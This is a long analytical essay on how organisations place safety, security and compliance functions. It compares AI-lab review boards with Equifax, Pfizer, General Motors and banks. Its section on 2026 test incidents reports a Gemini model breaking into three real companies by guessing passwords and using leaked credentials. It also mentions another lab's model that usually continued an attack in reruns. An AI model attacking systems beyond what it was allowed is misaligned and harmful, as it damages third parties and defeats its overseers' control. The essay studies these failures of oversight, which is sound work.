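The deputies belong to the security function. For the safety of the most capable models, Microsoft relied partly on the Deployment Safety Board, a review body it shared with OpenAI, in which it had invested billions of dollars. Microsoft said the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and they used the process for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

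In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The users did not know what they were talking to, and some had unpleasant experiences. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot's troubling behaviour months before its public launch.

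Microsoft's account of the test changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the missing approval to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After investigating further, it said that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. If the denial was an honest mistake, the people who answered for the company still did not know, more than a year after the test, that its product staff had gone around the review.

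A launch needed the joint board's consent, but the board apparently had no means of enforcing that rule. Microsoft already had a copy of the model, its engineers could connect it to Bing without approval, and nobody stopped the launch. The companies could have enforced the rule with a technical lock, for example by making Bing's release system block any new model without a recorded approval. They could also have defined more clearly what counted as a release. Engineers routinely test changes on small groups of live users, and a team in a hurry might sincerely think such a trial doesn't yet count as a release.

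The two companies also had no common boss, so a dispute between Microsoft's product staff and OpenAI's reviewers would have had to go to two chief executives whose companies had a large business deal. OpenAI's directors might have been able to help, but Windows Central reports that Sam Altman attended a meeting without mentioning the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

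Kokotajlo said that the joint board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it learned of the test. Microsoft released the new Bing in February 2023, and users soon received insulting, dishonest and sulky replies, so the company limited the chatbot's responses. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised by Business Today (2023). The harm was mostly embarrassment, but the Indian complaints were the kind of evidence that a safety review needs, and Microsoft had them months before the release. Staff may have read them and thought the problem was tolerable. Either way, a review body that approves a test after it has started can do little more than advise on later tests.

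### Google DeepMind's councils

Google's AI models come from Google DeepMind, which has its own safety bodies in addition to those elsewhere in Google. In 2025 it described two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs at the time were Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from very capable systems.

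Both councils have a role in the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. The framework defines critical capability levels, which are abilities that could let a model cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Staff test models regularly so that an alert comes before a model reaches one of these levels. Under the February 2025 version, an alert leads to a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve. The framework gives as examples the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

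The "and/or" leaves open how many of the three councils must approve a plan. If all three must, any of them can block a weak plan. If one is enough, and the managers who wrote the plan can choose which, they can take it to the council most likely to agree. The framework does not specify what happens when the councils disagree, and the first two consist of Google DeepMind's own people. A council of Google executives from outside the AI unit would be less influenced by the unit's launch dates, though perhaps less able to judge the evidence.

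A revision in September 2025 extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that might greatly speed up AI research. This helps because much of the trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 came from models that customers had never used. But the councils still decide on plans for a model that has reached a certain level of ability, and they are not set up to watch a hacking test while it runs.

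In its annual responsibility report, Google (2026) describes its approach to responsible AI as "fully embedded" with product development and research. This suggests integration more than independence, but the description is too general to show who evaluates the safety staff or who can overrule them.

Google DeepMind benefits from Google's security. The Frontier Safety Framework recommends how strongly to protect a model's weights at each critical level, and much of that protection comes from systems that Google built for other reasons and that a young company would need years to match. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Google rebuilt its login systems after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009. Google began recording many of the login tokens it issued so that it could recognise forgeries, and it replaced keys automatically where possible. Either measure could have helped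 against the 2023 attack on Microsoft.

Google has not said publicly whether Google DeepMind's security staff report to the AI unit's managers or to Google's central security organisation. It also has not said who could order the AI unit to stop an experiment the security team considered dangerous. The handling of one set of incidents in 2026 gives a few clues.

### Gemini's test incidents

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test run by Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. The model's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the fictional company had the same name as a real one and that the test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. Gemini got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into the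 other two by using login details it found in a public repository.

Google says the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. In a statement in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said its security staff made sure the three companies knew, but not when they were told. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) noted that Google named neither the companies nor the model. The public learned of the break-ins on 18 September, only because The Wall Street Journal had approached Google about them.

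Sources disagree about when Google found out. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm notified all the relevant labs in late July, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives the same date for Google. But 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), which summarises The Wall Street Journal, reports that Irregular informed Google in May.

The late July date has more support and fits the other known events. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July what it had found in its own tests, and Irregular may then have checked the tests it had run for other customers. If so, Google learned about its model's break-ins because Anthropic had searched its own records after an accident at another competitor. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google's monitoring had detected anything in the two months since May.

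The May date would be worse for both companies. Google would have known for about four months, instead of seven weeks, without telling the public. Irregular would have known that its test environment could leak while other labs were still using it. A warning in May might have led OpenAI and Anthropic to check their own tests two months earlier.

Google stayed silent because it did not regard the events as misalignment. It called them a case of "mistaken identity", and Adkins said the model had "acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that Google compared Gemini to ethical hackers who find flaws through companies' reward programmes. The comparison is weak because companies that run such programmes invite the hackers and limit what they may try. None of these three companies had invited Gemini to guess their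 passwords.

Stopping counts in the model's favour, but the Anthropic model that stopped its attack usually continued it in reruns. Google would need similar reruns to know whether Gemini would reliably stop, and it had not announced any when it confirmed the incidents.

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show more about how the labs managed a supplier than about the models. Irregular, the supplier, confirmed that all four labs' cases came from the same issue. Sabin cites a source who said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side expected the tests to run differently. Better supplier management would have prevented all of these break-ins. However, models in similar conditions behaved differently once they were online, so internet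 access cannot be the whole explanation.

Adkins, who spoke for Google, works in security engineering. That team contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests, which are normal jobs for a security function. But whether a model was misaligned is a question for safety researchers, and Google has not said whether either of Google DeepMind's councils considered it, or who decided that the answer made disclosure unnecessary.

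That decision affected people outside Google, because other labs and testing firms could have used the details in August, when they were rewriting their own rules. OpenAI has since adopted a lower bar for publication. Kai Chen, who works on alignment there, told The Wall Street Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern. Under that standard, Google would probably have published the Gemini incidents, whether its staff had filed them under security or safety.

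## Equifax: security under the legal department

In 2017, intruders stole personal data on about 148 million people from Equifax, an American company that compiles credit reports. Its chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer, while its IT staff reported to the chief information officer. Few companies put security under the legal department, and three official inquiries examined how this arrangement worked at Equifax.

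Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee spent 14 months on the fullest inquiry, reading more than 122,000 pages and recording interviews with three former employees. They found the breach "entirely preventable" (House Oversight Committee, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018). Democrats published a separate report the same day and complained that the majority had left out their suggestions for preventing future breaches (House Science Committee Democrats, *Top Dems Release New Staff Report on Equifax Breach*, 2018).

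The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, had already published *Data Protection* (2018) that August. Its auditors interviewed Equifax officials and read the company's documents but did not test its security themselves. A Senate subcommittee on investigations published its own report in March 2019.

### Why security sat with the lawyers

About ten years before the inquiries, Equifax's security chief reported to the chief information officer. The two had "strong personality conflicts" and could not work together, according to SANS's *The Congressional Report on Equifax Hack*, a commentary from a security training organisation. Equifax moved security to the legal department, and it was still there in 2017, although new people held both jobs by then.

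The chief information officer reported to the chief executive. Susan Mauldin, the security chief, reported to the chief legal officer, who reported to the chief executive. If Mauldin wanted a system fixed and the IT department disagreed, the chief executive was the lowest-ranking person with authority over both sides.

The House Oversight Committee criticised Equifax for unclear lines of authority in IT, which left a gap between writing policies and carrying them out. Security staff could tell people to install a patch (a software fix), but those people reported to another department.

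### From the warning to the theft

On 8 March 2017, a US government cybersecurity team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package for building web applications. The flaw let outsiders run commands on a vulnerable computer. Equifax used Struts in the online portal where people disputed mistakes in their credit reports. Two days after the warning, somebody found the flaw in the portal and got in, but took no data.

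Equifax's security staff sent the warning to more than 400 people and told anyone responsible for Struts to install the patch within 48 hours. GAO found that the mailing list was out of date and that the warning did not reach the people who would have had to act on it. The Senate subcommittee found that it did not reach a developer who knew the company used Struts, because the developer was not on the list and the developer's manager received the warning but did not forward it.

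Equifax later dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior IT executive, for not forwarding the email. The House staff noted that nobody had told him to forward it. His dismissal seems a poor way to assign blame, because a process that relies on one of 400 recipients guessing who else should know will eventually fail.

Equifax's second check for the flaw, a network scan a week later, missed the portal. According to the Senate subcommittee, a 2015 internal audit had found that Equifax lacked a complete inventory of its systems. This probably weakened both checks, because without an inventory it is hard to keep a mailing list current or to know whether a scan has covered everything.

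The thieves broke in on 13 May, more than nine weeks after the warning. Even a slow patching process would have stopped them if it had included the portal. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get from the portal's three databases into 48 others. They ran about 9,000 queries and went unnoticed for 76 days.

Equifax owned a device that should have spotted the attackers by inspecting encrypted traffic, but it could not read that traffic because a digital certificate had expired. The inquiries disagree about how long the certificate had been expired. GAO says it expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee says Equifax had gone 19 months without renewing it. On either account, the device was useless throughout the attack. The House staff also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring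 business-critical domains.

On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate and soon saw signs of the intrusion. That is good evidence that a working device would have shortened the attack considerably.

### When the chief executive knew

Staff took the portal offline on 30 July, and the chief executive, Richard Smith, heard about the attack the next day, only two days after its discovery. According to GAO, the security chief informed Smith in coordination with colleagues, but Smith told Congress that he heard from the chief information officer.

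Smith testified that he did not learn until 15 August that the intruders had probably stolen personal data. The full board met about the breach on 24 August, and Equifax told the public on 7 September.

Much of this delay came from the investigation. Equifax had to rebuild the thieves' queries on a separate system to see which ones had returned data, and then match incomplete records to people. It announced 143 million victims, raised the figure to 145.5 million in October and added about 2.4 million the following March. A different reporting line would not have made the investigation much faster. But a security chief who briefed Smith regularly might have prompted him to ask on 31 July what data an intruder could reach from the portal.

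### How much the structure explains

SANS concludes that the hack was "ultimately a people / structure issue" because IT and security rarely communicated. The individual failures only partly support this view.

| Failure | Direct cause | Likely effect of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Warning missed the developer | Old mailing list, and a manager who did not forward it | Moderate: security needed IT's knowledge of who ran what |
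| Scan missed the portal | Inadequate scan and no complete inventory | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Certificate expired | Nobody renewed it | Possible, if each department left it to the other |
| Thieves reached 48 more databases | Unencrypted passwords and no barriers between databases | Small: these were technical weaknesses |
| Chief executive learned the scale late | Slow reconstruction of the theft | Small |

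The first failure is hard to blame on the split between security and IT, because putting Mauldin under the chief information officer would not have made the manager forward the email. The warning had already passed from security to that manager, who was in the same chain of command as the developer.

It might not have given security much more attention either. The chief information officer told the Senate subcommittee that patching was a job for people six levels down. In the 2015 audit, two years before the theft, auditors had also told the company about more than 8,500 known, unpatched vulnerabilities. The subcommittee found that nobody carried out a follow-up audit.

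TransUnion and Experian, Equifax's main competitors, received the same Struts warning. The subcommittee found that they scanned more often than Equifax and kept inventories of their systems. Equifax could have done both without changing who reported to whom, though a security chief with more influence over IT might have got them done sooner.

The old arrangement gave security independence from IT. The chief information officer could not cut Mauldin's budget or write her appraisal, and nothing in the inquiries' main findings suggests that the lawyers suppressed the Struts warning. But Equifax lost the daily contact through which security staff learn that a forgotten portal runs on Struts, and it put nothing reliable in its place. It would have helped to have a shared inventory, a named owner for each system, and security specialists working among the engineers, like the deputy CISOs Microsoft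 later appointed.

### Equifax after the breach

Equifax created the post of chief information security officer, reporting directly to the chief executive. Officials told GAO that this should make security risks more visible to top management. Jamil Farshchi, who had held the same job at Home Depot, took over in February 2018. *Jamil Farshchi*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the job also covered physical security, privacy and fraud prevention.

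The new reporting line fixed the imbalance with IT, since both chiefs now had the same boss. It did not by itself produce an inventory or ensure that staff renewed certificates. Equifax addressed those problems separately, with a new process for finding and patching vulnerabilities, tools for continuous monitoring, and tighter restrictions on traffic between its servers.

By March 2024 the structure had changed again, and Farshchi was both chief information security officer and chief technology officer, according to Equifax (2024). The two departments, which had barely coordinated under separate executives, now had the same head. That makes coordination easier, but it leaves no separate security chief to object when technology work takes priority.

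In May 2025 Jeremy Koppen, an outside adviser to Equifax's security team after the 2017 breach, became security chief. Equifax (2025) did not say in its announcement whom Koppen reports to, and Equifax Canada has described Farshchi only as global chief technology officer. If Koppen reports to Farshchi, security is back under technology, roughly where it was before the quarrel.

Equifax says its security has improved a great deal. It reports a 2025 score of 4.4 on a widely used framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and says this is better than all major industry benchmarks. It attributes the assessment to an advisory firm it does not name. Such a score measures how mature a company's practices are, not whether they would stop an attack.

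Equifax has not disclosed another theft on the scale of 2017, but that is weak evidence that its security improved, because such thefts are rare at any one company. A company with a 5 percent chance of a huge breach each year would get through eight years without one about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), even if its security never improved.

Any real improvement also has several possible causes, so nobody can isolate the effect of the reporting line. Equifax has invested about $3 billion since 2018 in cloud technology and security infrastructure. In 2019 it agreed to a settlement with federal and state authorities worth at least $575 million, which required outside assessments of its security every two years and annual certification by the board. By then it had also replaced its chief executive, chief information officer and security chief.

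### What research says about reporting lines

Most security chiefs still work for the executive whose systems they check. IANS Research and Artico Search surveyed 662 CISOs, and 64 percent reported to IT executives, according to MSSP Alert. The other 36 percent reported to business leaders, according to IANS Research's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent Than Ever*. CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) lists 11 percent as reporting to the chief executive and 5 percent each to the finance chief, the chief risk officer and legal counsel.

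CISOs with executive titles are more likely to report outside IT. IANS Research found that the share of large-company CISOs with such titles rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025. But an executive title does not by itself give a CISO power over the people who install patches.

The survey measures how common each arrangement is, not how well it works. Even if it did measure that, it would be too small to compare the rarer arrangements. About 33 of the 662 CISOs (5%) report to legal counsel. If a tenth of companies had a serious breach in a given year, that group would have about three, and even a doubling of the risk would be hard to distinguish from chance.

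Supporters of moving security out of IT often quote an analysis of PwC's 2014 security survey, which had more than 9,000 respondents. Companies whose CISO reported to the chief information officer had 14 percent more downtime from security incidents and 46 percent higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. However, the companies estimated their own losses, and those that let the CISO report to the chief executive may also care more about security in general and spend more on it.

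Most peer-reviewed research examines related questions. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found that US public companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to report a breach. This supports including technical people among senior leaders, but it is not evidence for taking security away from IT, because those executives ran IT.

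*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs and colleagues, 2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach between 2005 and 2014. Recently formed committees accounted for much of the difference, and the association weakened as committees became established. New committees are unlikely to cause break-ins. Companies that feel exposed may be more likely to set one up, and a committee may also lead to more breaches being detected and disclosed.

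Companies choose their own structure, often because of their record, which weakens both studies and the PwC analysis. In the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small American companies, data breaches and the example of industry peers both influence whether a company puts a CISO in its top management team.

A made-up example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose the reporting line has no effect on breaches, and 10 of 100 companies suffer one. Five of those 10 then move their CISO under the chief executive, where 9 of the other 90 companies already have theirs. A researcher who surveys all 100 afterwards will find that 36 percent of companies with the CISO under the chief executive have had a breach (5 of 14), against 6 percent of the rest (5 of 86), and could wrongly conclude that this structure makes breaches more likely.

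Recording each company's structure before any breach would avoid this error, but it would not solve the problem that careful companies may choose different structures from careless ones. Companies also disagree on the remedy after a breach. After a huge theft of customers' card data in 2013, Target hired a CISO who reported to the chief information officer. Equifax had abandoned that arrangement years earlier and did not restore it after its own breach.

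## Compliance officers and General Motors: when legal staff hold the warnings

Equifax was unusual in putting security under its lawyers. Companies more often face the same choice with the chief compliance officer, the executive whose job is to keep a company within the law. This officer writes policies, trains staff, checks whether people follow the rules and investigates complaints. Much of this work resembles legal work, so some companies give it to the general counsel, who heads the legal department. US health regulators have advised against this since 1998.

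### Why health regulators want the posts apart

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services investigates fraud against public health programmes such as Medicare. In 1998, the inspector general's office published guidance for hospitals in the Federal Register, which said there was "some risk" in placing compliance under the general counsel or the finance chief. The office thought a separate compliance team would provide checks and balances and review the hospital's conduct more objectively. It limited this advice to hospitals large enough to make separation feasible.

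The HHS Office of Inspector General took a firmer position in its *General Compliance Program Guidance*, which covers the whole health industry. The office published it on 6 November 2023, according to Law360's *HHS Publishes New Federal Compliance Guidelines* (2023). Under the guidance, compliance officers "should not lead or report to the entity's legal or financial functions", give the company legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does. They should report either to the board or to the chief executive, with independent access to the board.

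Much of the other advice concerns the officer's access to information. The officer should be able to read any relevant record and interview anyone in the company. Employees should have several ways to report a problem without a supervisor diverting the report, and they should not have to go to their manager first. Directors should meet the officer at least quarterly and hold part of each meeting without managers. The officer's main duties are to advise, investigate and recommend, and they do not include an explicit power to halt work.

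The guidance is voluntary, and some organisations go against it by having legal counsel oversee the compliance officer. Kusserow (2023), in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, put the share at 15 percent. He is a former HHS inspector general who runs a compliance consultancy, so he has a professional interest in the officer's standing.

### The Pfizer settlement

The inspector general can require a company to separate compliance from its legal department as part of a settlement. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle allegations that it had illegally marketed several drugs. Its general counsel had overseen compliance until then, according to the ABA Journal's *Pfizer GC Loses Compliance Chief Role Under $2.3B Drug Marketing Settlement*. Lewis Morris, the inspector general's chief counsel, said the new structure should remove conflicts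 of interest and prevent Pfizer's lawyers from reviewing or editing the reports that the settlement required. The government would rely on those reports, and a lawyer defending Pfizer would have had good reason to soften them.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Pfizer barred the compliance chief from being, or working under, the general counsel or the finance chief. The compliance chief reported to the chief executive, briefed the board's audit committee at least quarterly and could go to it at any time. Each member of that committee had to sign a regular statement that, to the best of the committee's knowledge, the compliance programme was effective. If the committee could not say so, it had to explain why in writing. The heads of most business units also had to certify every year that their leadership teams had taken the appropriate steps to comply.

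Pfizer also had to tell the inspector general within five days if it replaced the compliance chief or did anything that would affect the chief's ability to do the job. This gave the chief some protection beyond a reporting line, because an outside authority would quickly hear of a dismissal and could ask about it. The safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had to write to the board's safety committee themselves.

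Pfizer was still completing an earlier integrity agreement, from 2004, when it signed this one. The earlier agreement with the inspector general had evidently not kept the company out of trouble, though some of the marketing may have predated it. Federal officials have also not always insisted on removing lawyers from the reporting chain. Under a 2012 settlement over foreign bribery, Pfizer's compliance chief again reported to the chief executive, but the compliance heads of its business units could report through either the compliance chief or the general counsel.

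### What courts and prosecutors look for

Outside health care, the main official standards deal more with compliance officers' access and resources than with their separation from lawyers. Federal judges consult the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) when they sentence a company. Under the manual, an effective compliance programme must give the person who runs it day to day adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. That person may work for the general counsel.

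The guidelines attach a price to this access. A convicted company starts with 5 points, and a higher score means a larger fine. An effective compliance programme takes off 3 points, but a company normally loses this credit if a senior executive took part in the crime. It can keep the credit if it meets four conditions:

- The people who run the programme have direct reporting obligations to the board or a board committee. They must have express authority to raise any suspected crime with it personally and promptly, and to report on the programme at least once a year.
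- The programme detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to.
- The company promptly reported the offence to the authorities.
- Nobody who runs the programme took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it.

Suppose a company with at least 5,000 employees faces a base fine of $50 million, and a senior executive was involved. The executive's involvement raises the company's score by 5 points to 10, which sets the fine at two to four times the base, or $100 million to $200 million. With the credit, the score is 7 and the range falls to $70 million to $140 million, before any other adjustments. A company could therefore save tens of millions of dollars partly because its compliance chief was allowed to speak directly to the board.

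Courts rarely give organisations credit for an effective compliance programme. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* reports that only one of the 36 organisations to which courts applied the fine rules in fiscal 2025 had one. Such programmes may still help, because a company with a good one may avoid committing crimes or persuade prosecutors not to charge it, and so never reach sentencing.

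Prosecutors have their own guide, the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. The September 2024 version was still in use in 2026, according to the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance. One of its three basic questions is whether a programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". To answer it, prosecutors ask whether compliance sits in the legal department, under a business unit or on its own, whether compliance staff have a direct line to the board, and whether senior managers attend when those staff meet directors. Prosecutors take account of a company's size, industry and other circumstances, so no answer is automatically wrong.

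Prosecutors also consider funding when they judge a compliance programme. *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (Appel, 2026) reported that Tysen Duva, head of the Department of Justice's Criminal Division, called it critically important that boards and senior executives approve ample resources for compliance. On 3 December 2026 the department announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence" (Department of Justice, 2026). Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) says this is the department's term for advanced AI. An AI developer under criminal investigation can therefore expect prosecutors to examine its compliance programme with its industry in mind.

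### The case for keeping compliance with the lawyers

The argument for separating compliance from legal is that the two jobs conflict when a company learns of a problem. The company's lawyer has to defend it and will naturally think about how an admission would look in court. A compliance officer has to bring the problem into the open while the company can still fix it. If one person holds both posts, or one works for the other, the company's defence may come first without anyone else knowing there was a choice.

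People who prefer to keep compliance in the legal department often cite attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose was to obtain legal advice. According to FindLaw's *OIG Issues Guidelines for Hospital Compliance Programs*, the inspector general's 1998 advice was among the most controversial parts of the hospital guidance because compliance work outside the legal department would lack that protection. A company might investigate less thoroughly if it expected the people suing it to obtain its notes.

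This drawback is real but limited. Privilege protects communications, not the facts in them, so emailing a measurement to a lawyer does not make the measurement itself privileged. A compliance officer can also ask a lawyer for legal advice, and that exchange can be privileged wherever the officer sits. A company that wants privilege to cover more of its safety work than this may be more worried about future lawsuits than about the danger.

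Influence is a better argument for the lawyers. A general counsel usually takes part in major decisions already, whereas a new compliance chief may have a separate budget but no influence over them. Two departments may also investigate the same complaint, or each may leave it to the other. The ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, advises that they must be seen to support the company's goals to be effective. Colleagues do tell more to someone they regard as an ally, but a lawyer who depends on that goodwill risks losing it by bringing unwelcome news.

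Michele DeStefano, a law professor, interviewed 70 general counsels and compliance chiefs about departmentalisation, DeStefano's term for removing compliance from the legal department. In *The Chief Compliance Officer*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, DeStefano hypothesises that separating the two pre-emptively may not make wrongdoing more visible, improve compliance or strengthen a company's commitment to it. DeStefano argues in *Creating a Culture of Compliance* that the government should instead reward companies that examine how people work and the informal networks that the organisation chart leaves out.

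DeStefano is right that a company can change its reporting lines and nothing else. Equifax's security chief was independent of the IT department and still could not get a patch installed. The objection is weaker in a case like Pfizer's, where the government imposed separation after an alleged offence and had a specific reason to keep the company's lawyers away from the reports. Culture is also much harder for a regulator to check than a reporting line, because a company that wants credit for a good culture can easily produce documents describing one.

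Neither side has strong evidence about outcomes. DeStefano's interviews record the opinions of people with a stake in the answer and do not measure how often their companies broke the law. The inspector general's office draws on more than 25 years of monitoring integrity agreements, but those companies had already been in trouble, and agreements like Pfizer's changed many things at once. Comparing companies directly would also be difficult because a better compliance team finds more violations. If one company commits 10 violations and detects 8, and another commits 20 and detects 6, the first looks worse although it committed half as many.

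### General Motors: a defect classed as an inconvenience

General Motors (GM) shows what can happen when a company's lawyers have the most alarming information. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags.

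GM took 11 years to begin recalling the cars, in February 2014, and eventually recalled about 2.6 million of them for the faulty ignition switch. That March it asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. When the results came out in June, GM had linked at least 13 deaths to the switch. A compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

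Engineers knew early on that the cars stalled. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* recounts from the report that they regarded stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", so it got much less attention than a safety fault would have. They did not understand that the airbags would fail if the switch turned off on the road. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in 2026, when the company said its agents' behaviour had not fitted the usual incident categories. An engineer who thinks a fault is merely annoying has no reason to report it to a compliance hotline, regardless of who runs the hotline.

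GM had a committee that might have made the connection. Valukas explains in his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that one of the groups considering changes to cars in production included engineers from different vehicle systems, so that somebody would recognise when a fault in one part affected another. The issue went through this group and many others, but nobody took charge of it. Valukas wrote that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable", in a passage quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014).

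GM's later investigation also went badly. Its product safety staff tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot, according to Insurance Journal (2014). Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved a stronger version for later cars, but the part number stayed the same. Investigators could not work out why the newer cars did not stall, and they did not compare the two switches.

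*CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) disputes part of this account. In it, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argues that Valukas omitted documents in which GM's most senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect. If so, it is harder to blame the engineers' label on ignorance, and an independent compliance officer could have held the engineers to the company's own standard.

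### What GM's lawyers knew

Lawyers in GM's product liability group encountered the fault through lawsuits that families brought after crashes in which the airbags had not opened. Outside lawyers warned them that GM could be liable for punitive damages, which juries award to punish a company, in addition to compensating the victim. In 2011 the legal staff asked engineers to look into the crashes, but the investigation dragged on for more than two years while the lawyers kept settling cases.

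GM's legal staff did not take the pattern to the general counsel, Michael Millikin. GM's rules gave them little reason to, since they could settle a case for less than $5 million without his approval. The amount of money at stake therefore determined which deaths he heard about. The approval limit made sense for controlling legal costs but was poorly suited to finding defects, because a series of modest settlements can be more alarming than one large one.

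According to the ACC Docket, junior lawyers tend to go through the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain there is a problem. This is a more convincing explanation for the silence than privilege, which does not stop one company lawyer from talking to another. Near-certainty is far too high a standard for a lethal fault. If missing a real defect is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, it is worth speaking up at any probability above 1 percent. But a junior lawyer who raises a false alarm bears the embarrassment personally, while the harm from staying quiet falls on drivers the lawyer will probably never meet.

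GM is therefore weaker evidence for separating compliance from legal than it first appears. Even if GM had had a compliance chief who reported to the chief executive, lawsuits would still have gone to the lawyers. The compliance chief would have needed a right to see the claims, like the access to records that the inspector general recommends, and enough engineering help to understand them. A rule sending any death with an unexplained airbag failure to both the general counsel and the head of safety engineering might have done as much good, without changing who reported to whom. AI developers could use a similar rule, because complaints and lawsuits from people harmed by a model are also likely to reach the lawyers before the safety researchers.

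Valukas cleared Millikin and the chief executive, Mary Barra, and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. But he was chairman of Jenner & Block, a law firm that worked for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety said the report amounted to a defence against criminal charges. Its concern about the arrangement was reasonable, because GM's outside lawyers were judging the conduct of its in-house lawyers. The report was still harsh, and GM published it even though the cover is marked as attorney-client privileged, a protection a company can waive when it decides that openness will serve it better.

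### What GM changed

GM fired 15 people over the affair, according to NAFUSA. They included a senior product liability lawyer and a vice president who dealt with regulators. Barra said the company would act on all of Valukas's recommendations, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*.

Barra had already created the post of vice president for global vehicle safety in March 2014 and given it to Jeff Boyer, a longtime GM engineer. Boyer became responsible for safety during development and after sale, including recalls. He reported to the head of vehicle engineering, which placed safety within engineering, and his regular updates to Barra and the board gave him a second reporting line. The post also made one person responsible for safety problems, which the committees had not done.

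Boyer's new post did not by itself give him the lawyers' information. Millikin addressed that separately. He told the Senate in July 2014 that he would review every case involving a death or serious injury before GM settled it or took it to trial, and would look for unresolved engineering questions. This changed the rule that had kept him uninformed without changing the legal department's place in the company.

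GM recalled nearly 30 million vehicles worldwide in 2014, for many different faults. At a July hearing in Congress, the subcommittee's chair, Claire McCaskill, called the record number of recalls a good sign. It does suggest that warnings were getting through, but GM was also under criminal investigation that year and agreed in 2015 to forfeit $900 million, so its managers had strong reason to recall a doubtful car whoever Boyer reported to. A better test of the new structure would be how long GM took to get from the first complaint to a recall for defects that appeared after the scrutiny had faded.

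## Banks: chief risk officers and board risk committees

Equifax and General Motors each reorganised after a single disaster while changing much else, so it is hard to tell what the new structures achieved. Banking provides better evidence. Many banks have a chief risk officer (CRO), who measures and limits the risks the whole company takes. The CRO is a top executive at some banks and a minor official at others. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit these banks at about the same time, and each bank's losses can be measured from its accounts and share price.

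### Scoring the risk function at 72 banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the Journal of Finance published the following year, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies. These held 78 percent of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. The two economists went through company filings by hand and built a Risk Management Index from six facts about each bank in each year from 1994 to 2009:

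- whether the bank had a CRO, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
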